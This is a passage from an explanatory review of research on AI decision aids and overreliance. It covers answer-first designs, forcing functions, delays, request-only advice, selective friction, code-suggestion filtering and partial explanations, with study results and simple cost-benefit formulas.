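Answering first might add little time, plausibly because everyone had to judge the same 33 findings and the radiologists who answered first often spent little time on the AI's output afterwards. If this is the reason, they saved time by largely ignoring the advice, and a company that had paid for the AI would be unlikely to see that as an advantage.

For every finding, participants also indicated whether they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. Both groups wanted one for only about 1% of findings, but in different circumstances. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's advice from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the pattern reversed, at 1% and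 3%. So radiologists who saw the advice from the start seem to have taken disagreement as a sign that a case needed another look.

The accuracy figures do not capture errors that these requests could prevent, because no colleague actually gave an opinion. The differences are also uncertain because some participants never asked for an opinion. Colleagues who use the same AI may be less independent than they appear. Radiologists who saw its output at once agreed with one another more than those who answered first (0.55 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

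The radiologists who answered first also found the AI less useful. They called it helpful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. The gap was under 10 percentage points for the first five images and reached 30 for the last five. On a seven-point scale, they rated whether the AI made them faster at 2.5 on average, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Only the difference in speed ratings is reasonably unlikely to be due to chance. Willingness to use the tool at work did not differ significantly (3.2 against 4.2). Still, this is better evidence of dislike than the correlations in the meal experiment, because it compares people who used different designs.

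### Doctors who did revise their answers

In a later trial, doctors made much more use of advice they saw after answering. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was GPT-4 with special instructions but no additional training. In one group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary sources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The other 27 used the system from the start.

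In both groups, the AI could show where its assessment agreed and disagreed with the doctor's and comment on each diagnosis. This comparison was a regular step for doctors who had answered first and optional for the others. The doctors then submitted their final answers, which graders scored without knowing which group they came from. The 19-point scale covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

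| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI's output | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's output first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors who saw the AI first scored 3 points higher than those who answered first, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it can't rule out a moderate advantage for seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher. This difference was significant, but it was one of several secondary comparisons.

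The 75% in the first row is the score for the first answers of the same doctors, before they saw the AI's output, so their gain of 7 points includes any improvement that a second look at the case would have brought without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their score rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's output and fell in 12. The trial did not record which of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so these figures don't measure overreliance or underreliance.

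Several differences could explain why these doctors revised their answers so much more than the radiologists did. The doctors' AI scored 12 points above their first answers, whereas the X-ray model was only about 4 points more accurate than the radiologists. The doctors' interface also showed disagreements side by side and required them to keep or change their answers. And a doctor can add a diagnosis to a list without admitting that the others were wrong, while a radiologist has to switch from "no" to "yes". The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered.

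The order also affected the AI's output. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers in along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so. Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three that a doctor had initially proposed. It did in 48% of 29 cases where the model had received the doctor's answers, but in only 3% of 29 matched cases where it had not. For the next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

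Showing the model the doctor's answers before it assesses the case undermines the purpose of a second opinion. A doctor who overlooks a disease may get back a list influenced by that oversight and mistake it for independent confirmation. The interface can avoid this by sending the model only the case, saving its assessment, and then adding the doctor's answers.

Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case on average, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's advice first, but this difference could be due to chance. Six doctors in the answer-first group did not always follow the instructions, for example pasting in the case without their answers. Without these six, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the difference of 92 seconds was statistically significant. Excluding them after the fact weakens the comparison, but the result suggests that answering first takes longer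 when people actually do it. Unlike the radiologists, both groups liked the system about equally, and at least 95% of each said they would use it in their daily work.

In the version they published in 2026, Everett and colleagues describe these effects as hypotheses for further study because the doctors worked on written cases rather than treating patients. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, as summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, also favours seeing the AI's output early. Clinicians did better when they considered the output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. This supports the trial's findings only loosely, because a hand-off need not involve a recorded first answer.

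### Biased advice

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* distinguishes occasional mistakes in AI advice from systematic ones, which people may go on to repeat. A careful person can find a wrong flag on an X-ray by checking the image. But suppose an AI rates the same behaviour as more dangerous when the patient belongs to a particular minority. Each rating may look reasonable alone, so thinking harder about one case may not reveal the bias, which shows up only when someone compares many cases.

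Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error in the experiment on psychiatric violence risk mentioned earlier, where three forcing functions failed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise the result in a single clause, without describing the three designs or giving the effect sizes, so it can't be treated as evidence against recording a first answer in particular. The forcing functions may have failed because nothing on the screen could show users that a prediction of a patient becoming violent was wrong, whereas users can see in a photograph of a meal that an AI has overlooked the rice.

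Professional training may not solve the problem either. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between sending medical help and sending the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions remained unbiased.

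People in this experiment made good judgements before the AI influenced them, so recording their first answers would have preserved those judgements. This would have helped only if people had then kept their answers, and the experiment did not test whether they would. Changing the wording of the advice worked without an extra step. Adding steps may even backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which cognitive forcing functions may have increased automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over one's own judgement.

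### When a first answer reduces errors

Disagreeing with the AI more often does not necessarily mean making fewer errors. On a question with two possible answers, advice can change the result only when the person and the AI disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. Let M be the AI's accuracy and H the person's accuracy without it. The share of questions where only the AI is right, minus the share where only the person is right, equals M − H, because the questions that both get right cancel out.

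Now suppose that recording an answer makes people less willing to switch, and equally so whether the AI is right or wrong. If they keep their own answer in an additional share k of all disagreements, the error rate changes by

ΔE = k(M − H)

When people keep their own answer more often, they agree with the AI less, but they make fewer errors only if they are more accurate than the AI. If the AI is more accurate, they make more errors. In the X-ray experiment, the AI's accuracy (M) was 0.94. The radiologists' own accuracy (H) was about 0.90, judging from those who answered first, who barely changed their answers. At these accuracies, keeping their own answer in an additional half of all disagreements (k = 0.5) would add 2 errors per 100 findings.

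Answering first can still help when the AI is more accurate than the person, if it makes people more selective, so that they resist wrong advice much more than right advice. The radiologists initially disagreed with the AI on about 12 findings in 100. Given the two accuracies, the AI was right on about 8 of these and the radiologist on about 4. Answering first would therefore help them only if it reduced the rate of switching to the AI's answer more than twice as much for wrong advice as for right advice. Fogliato and colleagues don't report how many of the 70 revisions were correct, and Everett and colleagues didn't separate right advice from wrong, so neither experiment shows whether people became more selective.

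Fogliato and colleagues would rather show the AI's output from the start and add a check. They suggest that when radiologists disagree with the AI on a critical finding and the AI is confident, they give written reasons or get a colleague's opinion. They did not test this. It would make disagreeing more work than agreeing, so it might protect correct advice but let through more errors that the AI is confident about.

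Whether answering first reduces errors also depends on what information the radiologists and the model have. The X-ray model works from a single image. Radiologists normally have several views and the animal's history, but the experiment gave them neither. With that information, they might be more accurate than the model, and answering first would then prevent errors even if its only effect were to make them less likely to switch to the model's answer.

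## Delaying advice, giving it on request and choosing when to show it

An interface can hold back advice without asking users to answer first. The meal experiment included two such designs, a 30-second wait and a button that revealed the suggestion, but it was too small to judge either on its own. In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) studied delay by itself, varying how long an algorithm took to give advice. Across a series of online and in-person experiments with simple visual recognition tasks, slower responses led people to follow good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less.

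In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. Buçinca and colleagues had hoped people would use their 30-second wait in roughly this way.

Park's result is about telling a good algorithm from a bad one, not about spotting a good algorithm's occasional mistakes. Someone who more closely follows an algorithm that is right 95% of the time will usually do better, but may also accept more of its mistakes. A delay helps people catch those mistakes only if they use it to work out their own answer.

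### Time to think and time to wait

People can also be given extra time after the advice appears. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people had between 10 and 25 seconds for each decision, depending on the condition. When the AI's prediction was wrong, they disagreed with it about 15 percentage points more often with 25 seconds than with 10. The researchers interpreted this as weaker anchoring. The result covers only wrong predictions, and thinking longer can also lead people to reject correct ones.

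Delay seems to have a different effect in conversations with a chatbot. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 US adults do three short writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The first word of every response appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest followed at a fixed speed. The program produced the longer delays by holding back text the model had already written.

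People who waited longer rated the answers as more thoughtful, giving them 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). Trust and workload did not differ significantly, and people sent about as many requests and copied about as much text whatever the delay.

Few participants seem to have made use of the delay. Of the 140 who noticed a delay and described its effect, 63 said it made little or no difference and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five mentioned doing something useful, such as rereading the instructions or planning the next request. The task description stayed on the screen throughout, so the others could have done the same.

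The results may differ from Park's because the tasks differ. A person looking at a picture can make an estimate in a few seconds and then compare it with the algorithm's, but drafting half an article in one's head while a chatbot writes it is much harder. Tan and colleagues suggest using the pause to ask users a question, such as what the answer should include, which would be closer to asking them for a provisional answer. They did not test this or count errors. If people do think better of an answer because they waited for it, even when they spent the wait idle, the delay could make a wrong answer more convincing.

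However, a slow response does not make an algorithm's prediction seem any better, according to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* (Efendić et al., 2020). People take slowness as a sign of effort from both humans and algorithms, but they discount the algorithm's effort because they think prediction is easy for it.

Much larger data from everyday use suggest that the way an answer appears matters more than the wait. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. When a model had answered the same question before, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which the visitor watched being written, or showed the stored one all at once. Identical texts won 57% of their decisive votes when visitors watched them being written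 and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called the texts incorrect more often when they appeared all at once.

The length of the wait had no such effect. When heavy traffic slowed answers that were already appearing word by word, the slower answers did not get more votes. Chen and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the time. Doubling it did make visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. A follow-up question is one of the few ways to test a chatbot's answer without leaving the page, so a delay meant to encourage checking could discourage some of it.

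### Asking for the answer twice

Giving advice only on request lets people decide whether to see it. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) made such advice slightly harder to request in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*. Their 100 US participants answered multiple-choice questions on four school and university subjects and could press a button to highlight the AI's choice. The choices came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already old by then, and the researchers lowered its accuracy in two of the subjects.

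Everyone first took a quiz with five questions per subject. In the *selective friction* group of 53 people, anyone who beat the model in a subject had to click twice to see its predictions in that subject. The first click brought up a message asking whether they really wanted to see the prediction, with the model's average score out of 10 and an estimate of their own score. The other group needed only one click.

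| | Foreign policy | Mathematics | Computer science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 30% | about 30% | 60% | about 90% |
| People in the friction group who met the extra step | 42 | 49 | 12 | 0 |
| Participants' accuracy, one click | 40% | 67% | 55% | 67% |
| Participants' accuracy, friction group | 46% | 66% | 58% | 67% |
| Their guess at the model's accuracy, one click | 53% | 63% | 58% | 60% |
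| Their guess at the model's accuracy, friction group | 45% | 57% | 53% | 55% |

The friction group looked at the AI's answer significantly less often in all four subjects. Differences in accuracy were small, and none was significant. Collins and colleagues describe this as less overreliance with little loss of accuracy, but they measured how often people looked at an answer, not how often they accepted a wrong one. Several participants said they clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

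A benefit should have shown up in mathematics, where the model was wrong on about 70% of the questions. If people had been copying its answers, seeing fewer of them should have raised their scores. But their accuracy was 67% in one group and 66% in the other. Perhaps few had been copying, since the program told them after every question whether they were right and, if they had looked at the model's answer, whether it was right. The standard errors are 5 to 6 points, so the experiment could also have missed a real gain.

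Interrupting people selectively can also change their behavior where they are not interrupted. The friction group never met the extra step in biology, the one subject where the model was excellent, yet they asked for help there less often than the other group. Collins and colleagues call this a *spillover*. They suggest that people who had read about the model's poor scores in other subjects took it to be poor in general, or that being told they had beaten it made them more confident overall. The friction group's guesses in the table are 5 to 8 points lower in every subject, which fits the first explanation, though these differences are small next to their standard errors. The lower guesses were closer to the truth in mathematics but further from it in biology, where people already underrated the model by 30 points.

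Biology scores did not fall, but with standard errors of 4 to 5 points, the study could have missed a 10-point loss. Both groups also scored about 23 points lower than they would have by copying the model every time. Any interface that makes advice optional risks leaving useful advice unused, because people have to know that they need help before they ask for it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier research on online surveys, often fewer than 10% of respondents opened the optional explanations.

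It is also unclear whether the design worked because the message added a click or because it gave people new information. One participant wrote that being told how the scores compared was "a major factor". Showing the same two scores beside an ordinary button might have been just as effective.

The scores were imprecise. Someone guessing at random among four options gets at least two of five questions right 37% of the time, and that score was enough to beat a model with 30% accuracy. So some people will have been told that they were better than the AI when they had only guessed well.

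The friction group took only about 4 to 5 seconds longer per question in foreign policy and mathematics, and about the same time in computer science. Collins and colleagues did not generally find a significant difference. Everyone had to stay on each question for at least 15 seconds, which may have hidden some of the time added by the second click.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

Collins and colleagues interrupted people who had beaten the model in a quiz. A more general rule compares what an interruption is expected to save with what it is expected to cost, for each suggestion separately. Let q be the chance that this particular suggestion is wrong. The extra step lowers the acceptance of wrong suggestions by d and raises the rejection of right ones by g. If L is the loss from accepting a wrong suggestion, M the loss from rejecting a right one and T the cost of the time, the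 step is worth adding when

q·d·L > (1 − q)·g·M + T

The left side is the loss from errors that the step would prevent. The right side is the correct advice that would be lost because of the step, plus the time the step takes.

In a hypothetical office, a mistake of either kind takes 60 minutes to repair later, so L = M = 60. The extra step takes half a minute, lowers the acceptance rate for wrong suggestions by 20 percentage points (d = 0.20) and raises the rejection rate for right ones by 3 points (g = 0.03). The condition becomes 12q > 1.8(1 − q) + 0.5, which holds when more than one in six suggestions is wrong (q > 1/6).

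Suppose the AI makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, and the system can pick out 20 as doubtful. Six of those 20 are wrong, as are four of the other 80.

| Where the step appears | Saved by stopping wrong advice | Lost by rejecting right advice | Time spent on the step | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 suggestions | 120 min | 162 min | 50 min | 92 min lost |
| The 20 doubtful ones | 72 min | 25 min | 10 min | 37 min gained |
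| 20 chosen at random | 24 min | 32 min | 10 min | 18 min lost |

The step is worthwhile only when the system can identify the doubtful suggestions, so its value depends almost entirely on how accurate the estimate of q is. If a model is overconfident when it is wrong, its worst suggestions will get a low q and pass without a check.

The consequences of each mistake matter as much. If accepting an error lost 600 minutes and rejecting a correct suggestion still lost only 60, the threshold would fall from one in six to about one in fifty, and the step would be worth using on all 100 suggestions. In practice, accepting an error is often much worse than rejecting a correct suggestion. A pharmacist who doubts a correct dose loses a few minutes looking it up, whereas a wrong dose can injure someone.

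The formula leaves out spillover, the step's effect on suggestions shown without it, which can undo the gain. Of the 80 suggestions without the step, 76 are right. If the interruptions elsewhere made people reject 1% of those 76, they would lose another 46 minutes, more than the 37 gained, unless they also became better at catching the four wrong ones. People may instead come to assume that somebody has checked the suggestions without a warning, and then accept the four wrong ones more readily.

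### Learning whom to help, and when

The rule depends on numbers that nobody has in advance, so several groups have tried to learn from data when AI support would help. Collins and colleagues list three attempts. Ma and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to people's earlier decisions and used it to choose when to show AI support. Bhatt and colleagues learned a policy for each person while that person was working. Buçinca and colleagues estimated from recorded data whether support would help (*Towards optimizing human-centric objectives in AI-assisted decision-making with offline reinforcement learning*, 2024).

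*Reinforcement learning* means learning which actions lead to the best results, as measured by a score called the reward. Here, an action is a kind of support, such as showing a recommendation or showing nothing. "Offline" means that the program learns from a fixed record of earlier decisions instead of experimenting on new people. This is safer, but if the record contains few cases in which beginners worked without help, it provides little evidence of how they would manage. The designer also has to choose the reward. A program rewarded for correct final answers may learn to show a good model's advice to everybody, while one rewarded for what people learn may withhold it.

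Liu and colleagues used signals from the body instead. Their 32 participants answered survey-style general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while sensors measured the electrical activity of their skin and a program tracked their mouse movements. The program used these signals to predict when a person was struggling, and then offered an explanation by a language model. Each participant tried three versions of the program, which adjusted its threshold for offering help towards the person's state, away from it, or at random. All three versions offered adaptive help, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing.

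Accuracy rose from 41% to 62% with the well-timed help, and the share of moments when people needed help but did not get it fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. Participants rated this version more efficient and dependable, and accepted its offers most often.

This is a large improvement for a small experiment, but it addresses people missing useful advice, which is nearly the opposite of overreliance. The program estimated whether the person was having difficulty, not whether the model's explanation would be right. People who are struggling are also the least able to notice a wrong explanation. Before copying this design where the model often errs, designers would want to know how many wrong explanations people accepted when they most wanted help.

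### Hiding code suggestions

Programming assistants make suggestions all day, and reading a useless one takes time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when GitHub Copilot, which proposes code whenever a programmer pauses, should keep quiet. If the programmer sees a suggestion, she has to check it. If she accepts it she may have to edit it, and if she rejects it she writes the code herself. Showing the suggestion saves time on average only if the probability that she accepts it is above

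P* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 4 seconds, waiting for it takes 1, writing the code takes 30, and editing an accepted suggestion takes 5. Then P* is 5/25, or 20%, so the assistant should hide any suggestion the programmer has less than a 20% chance of accepting.

Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate most of these times well, so their program predicts only the probability that a programmer will accept a suggestion. It first uses the existing code to decide whether a suggestion is worth generating. If that is unclear, it lets the model generate one and then decides whether to show it. In a test on records of 168,000 suggestions that Copilot had shown to 535 programmers, the program could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected 95% of those.

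This analysis was retrospective, so no programmer worked with the filter, and it did not test whether the finished programs contained fewer bugs. There is little reason to expect fewer, because hiding a suggestion that the programmer would have rejected saves her attention but keeps no error out of the code. The suggestions that cause overreliance are wrong but look right, so programmers tend to accept them, and a filter based on acceptance will show them.

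The formula can account for this by including the time spent fixing bugs. In the example above, a suggestion with an 80% chance of acceptance saves 15 seconds on average. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she accepts it with a bug that later takes 10 minutes to fix, and that her own code would not have had that bug. The expected time lost to the bug is then 30 seconds, twice what the suggestion saves, so the assistant should hide the suggestion or add a check, even though she would probably have accepted it.

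Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In a smaller set of 1,096 suggestions, 21 programmers had labelled their own activity at each moment, such as thinking about the code or reading documentation. With these labels, a model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, compared with 62% without them. Mozannar and colleagues warn against using acceptance as a reward for choosing among suggestions, because this can lead to worse ones. Clicks are easy to collect in large numbers, but they are poor evidence of whether the code was right.

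### When the same prompt keeps coming back

All these designs assume that an interruption still works after people have seen it many times. *Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. A person who has confirmed a hundred harmless actions may confirm the next one before reading it. For example, coding assistants that ask for permission before running a command can do so many times in one task.

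Habituation shrinks both d and g in the rule above. If each fell to a quarter of its value in the office example while the step still took half a minute, interrupting people on the 20 doubtful suggestions would gain less than 2 minutes instead of 37. When the step is only a button, people who have stopped reading also stop spending time on it, so it does little harm by itself. But a manager who sees a confirmation for every action may wrongly believe that someone checked each one.

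The experiments were too short to show how quickly this happens. Tan and colleagues' participants took a median of 25 minutes, and Collins and colleagues planned for 30. Participants in the friction group saw the extra step at most ten times per subject, and the paper gives only one click rate per subject. A prompt that worked the first time and failed by the tenth would therefore look the same as one that worked moderately well throughout.

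The approval rate alone is not enough to detect habituation either. If 2% of an assistant's requests are harmful, a perfectly careful person approves 98% of them and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Researchers could tell the two apart by planting an occasional harmful request over weeks of ordinary work and recording how many people approve the planted requests early on and how many do later.

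Choosing when to interrupt should slow habituation, because people see fewer prompts and a larger share of them involve a real mistake. In the office example, 30% of the interrupted suggestions are wrong, compared with 10% if the step appears for every suggestion, so people have more reason to keep reading the prompts.

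## Giving only part of the AI's answer or explanation

An interface can also show the AI's advice straight away but leave some of it out. It might name an answer and give only some of the reasons, or give all the reasons and let the person work out the answer. This is meant to help people notice when an argument fails, because they have to complete it themselves. But they may instead accept or ignore the suggestion without making that effort.

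De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations as a cognitive forcing function in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path in a weighted graph, a network of points joined by lines that each have a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations worked better than no explanation but worse than full ones. This fits poorly with the idea behind the design, because full explanations leave people the least to work out for themselves.

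### One wrong route, explained three ways

Leaving out part of an AI's answer or explanation can hide a mistake, as an invented example shows. A graph has six points, A to F, joined by seven lines, with lengths in parentheses: A–B (4), A–C (2), B–D (5), C–E (3), D–E (1), D–F (2) and E–F (7). Of the four routes from A to F that visit no point twice, the shortest is A–C–E–D–F, at 8. Suppose the AI misreads the length of D–E as 7 and therefore recommends A–B–D–F, at 11.

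| Explanation | What the person reads | What it takes to find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | Take A–B–D–F | Find the other three routes and add up all four |
| Partial | Take A–B–D–F: 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 | Find the other three routes and add them up |
| Full | Take A–B–D–F: 4 + 5 + 2 = 11. The others are longer. A–C–E–F: 2 + 3 + 7 = 12. A–C–E–D–F: 2 + 3 + 7 + 2 = 14. A–B–D–E–F: 4 + 5 + 7 + 7 = 23 | Compare seven lengths with the graph |

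Someone who reads the full explanation doesn't have to find any routes, only compare the numbers with the picture. The 7 between D and E does not match. Correcting it lowers that route's total from 14 to 8, which is less than the total for the AI's route. The partial explanation saves the reader one addition, but everything in it is true, so a careful reader could check every number and still accept the wrong route.

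Showing only part of an explanation can also hide a grammar mistake. Suppose an AI wrongly changes "the list of names is long" to "the list of names are long". If it explains that the verb must agree with "names", a reader may notice that the list is long, not the names. If the interface shows only the general rule that a verb must agree with its subject, the explanation is correct but makes the wrong edit more convincing.

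### The effort of checking

An earlier theory can explain the results of these experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is a strategic choice, though people may not be aware of making it. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's suggestion or simply accept it. Each option takes some effort and brings some benefit, such as money or the satisfaction of getting the answer right. People check when checking is less work than doing the task themselves and a right answer is worth the effort.

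A simplified version of the account fits in two conditions. Let c be the effort of checking a suggestion, s the effort of solving the problem alone, q the chance that the suggestion is wrong and L what a wrong answer costs the person, all except q measured in seconds of effort. If checking always reveals a mistake, the person checks when

c < s and c < qL

Suppose solving the graph alone takes 60 seconds, the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, and a person would spend up to 120 seconds to avoid a mistake that was certain to happen. This person will spend up to qL, or 30 seconds, on checking. If checking takes 55 seconds without an explanation, 40 with a partial one and 15 with a full one, they check only when given the full explanation. Someone who cares more about being right, with L at 180 seconds, will spend up to 45 seconds, so they also check when given the partial one. In a large group,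 each reduction in checking time therefore leads some more people to check, which gives the order that de Jong and colleagues found.

The second condition is harder to meet when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is wrong only one time in 20, qL for the first person falls to 6 seconds, and even the full explanation is no longer worth 15 seconds of their time. L also measures only the loss to the person who checks, which may be much smaller than the harm the mistake does to a patient or client.

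Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies in which people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The paper gives a total of 731 participants, but the sample sizes listed for the five studies add up to 1,156, perhaps because some studies share data. Using mazes let the researchers vary the difficulty of the task and of the explanation separately.

In the study that varied maze difficulty, explanations did not change overreliance in easy mazes. In harder ones, people who received an explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received only the AI's answer. Two more studies varied the explanation and found that it reduced overreliance more when it took less effort to understand. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes some of the formats. Written turn-by-turn directions did not reduce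 overreliance, probably because following them through a large maze is nearly as much work as finding the exit. Other versions drew the route in red, which makes it easy to see when the route stops at a wall.

The remaining studies were about benefits. In one, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. In another, 76 people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easier to understand or the mazes were harder.

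### Making people think or making checking cheap

Buçinca and colleagues based their forcing functions on the view that people need a push to engage with explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that people will check without being compelled if checking is easy enough. They point out that in many earlier experiments, checking the AI's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In a reading comprehension test, for example, working through the explanation is about as much work as reading the passage.

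Partial explanations are a useful way to test whether the main problem is that people don't think or that checking takes effort. If people don't think, leaving them something to work out should help, and a partial explanation could beat a full one. The full explanation should win if the main problem is the effort of checking. The experiments by de Jong and colleagues favour the second view, at least for tasks where a full explanation contains everything needed to check the AI's answer.

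But the meal experiment suggests that making the AI's answers easy to check is not enough. The planted errors were easy to spot in the photograph, yet few people given simple explanations found the right ingredient. More did so with a forcing function. Vasconcelos and colleagues would answer that looking for the ingredient without the explanation also took little effort, so the explanation saved none. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why most people neither checked the AI's answer nor looked for the ingredient themselves. Perhaps they didn't care enough about getting the right answer to spend a few seconds on it.

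Making people stop and think is compatible with making the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe forcing functions as a way of changing how much effort it takes to accept or check an answer. A 30-second wait slows quick acceptance and a red line through a maze speeds up checking, so both narrow the time difference between accepting and checking. By this reasoning, a partial explanation is an odd design, because withholding information to make people think also makes the answer harder to check. A designer who wants people to stop and think could show the full explanation and add the interruption somewhere else.

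### Tasks where the explanation is hard to check

A harder task encourages checking only if the explanation stays easy to judge. Finding the exit takes longer in a larger maze, but a person can still follow a red line quickly. Many real decisions are hard because the person lacks knowledge, which also makes the explanation hard to judge. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024) found that explanations listing the features behind a prediction reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, the opposite of the pattern in the mazes.

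The partial-explanation experiments fit this pattern. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) looks back on them and reports that participants engaged with the forcing design when they felt able to reason on their own and otherwise relied on the AI. If so, withholding part of an explanation works worst for the people who most need protection from a wrong suggestion, because they cannot work out the missing part themselves.

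An explanation can also be useful even when people find it harder to understand. In an experiment on loan approvals with 288 people, Cau (2025) compared several kinds, including *counterfactual* explanations, which describe what would have changed the AI's prediction, such as a higher income. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable, but were more accurate overall with them and relied more on correct predictions. Explanations based on the features of the application did not improve accuracy. The difference may arise because a counterfactual, unlike a list of influential features, gives people a specific claim to test against what they know about loans.

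The evidence on Need for Cognition is also mixed. De Jong and colleagues found effects similar to those in the meal experiment, where people who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more from forcing functions. Cau found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low Need for Cognition scores. But Cau's experiment compared explanations rather than forcing functions, so both results may be right.

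A designer might also withhold part of the answer to help people learn. De Jong suggests that a beginner may benefit from reasoning without the AI's advice, while an expert who can judge that advice directly may find this tedious. Adapting the interface to each person would require the system to assess their competence, which professionals might resent. He also notes that researchers have mostly tested such designs in single sessions, which are too short to show whether people's independent judgement improved.

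### A disclaimer, coloured words and a missing answer

An interface can also withhold the answer itself, rather than part of the explanation. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared this approach with two other changes to advice from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model. They recruited 400 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed responses from 397. Participants answered each question, saw the advice and then answered again.

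Two questions came from the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and had five answer choices each. The other two asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. The researchers prepared both right and wrong advice and randomly chose which a participant saw, so the error rate reflects their design rather than GPT-4o's accuracy.

The control group saw the model's answer and its reasons. The other three groups saw modified versions:

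- The disclaimer group saw the same advice followed by a sentence that reminded them to verify it, because the model might not know the full context.
- The highlighting group saw uncertain words in colour. Tokens with a generation probability below about 37% appeared in red, and those between about 37% and 61% in pink.
- The implicit-answer group saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it. For the jars, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation. The advice might estimate 12 layers of 40 beans, for example, and leave the multiplication to the participant.

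Reliance on an estimate can be partial, so Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and changes the guess to 400 has a weight of advice of 0.5. In the table, people count as following advice on the jars if they moved more than halfway towards it. "Better" and "worse" advice are relative to the person's first guess, so a poor estimate still counts as better advice if the first guess was even further off. The table excludes cases where the person and the model already agreed. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

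| | LSAT: followed wrong advice | LSAT: did not follow right advice | Jars: followed worse advice | Jars: did not follow better advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38%* | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37%* | 42% | 45%* | 55% |

On the logic questions, all three groups followed wrong advice less often than the control group. People who saw highlighting or an implicit answer also seem to have rejected right advice more often, by 14 and 8 percentage points respectively. Those increases could be due to chance, as could the apparent decrease among people who saw the disclaimer. If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice count equally, these figures imply that highlighting reduces the total of such decisions only when the advice is wrong in more than about 44% of the cases where the person and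 the model first disagree. For an implicit answer, the threshold is about 30%. The thresholds for reducing final errors would be higher, because switching from one wrong answer to another counts as overreliance here but adds no error.

None of the interventions significantly changed final accuracy. Across all four groups, participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right before the advice and 46.1% after it. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their first answer and the advice. For the jars, the average error was 45.7% of the true number before the advice and 47.0% after it.

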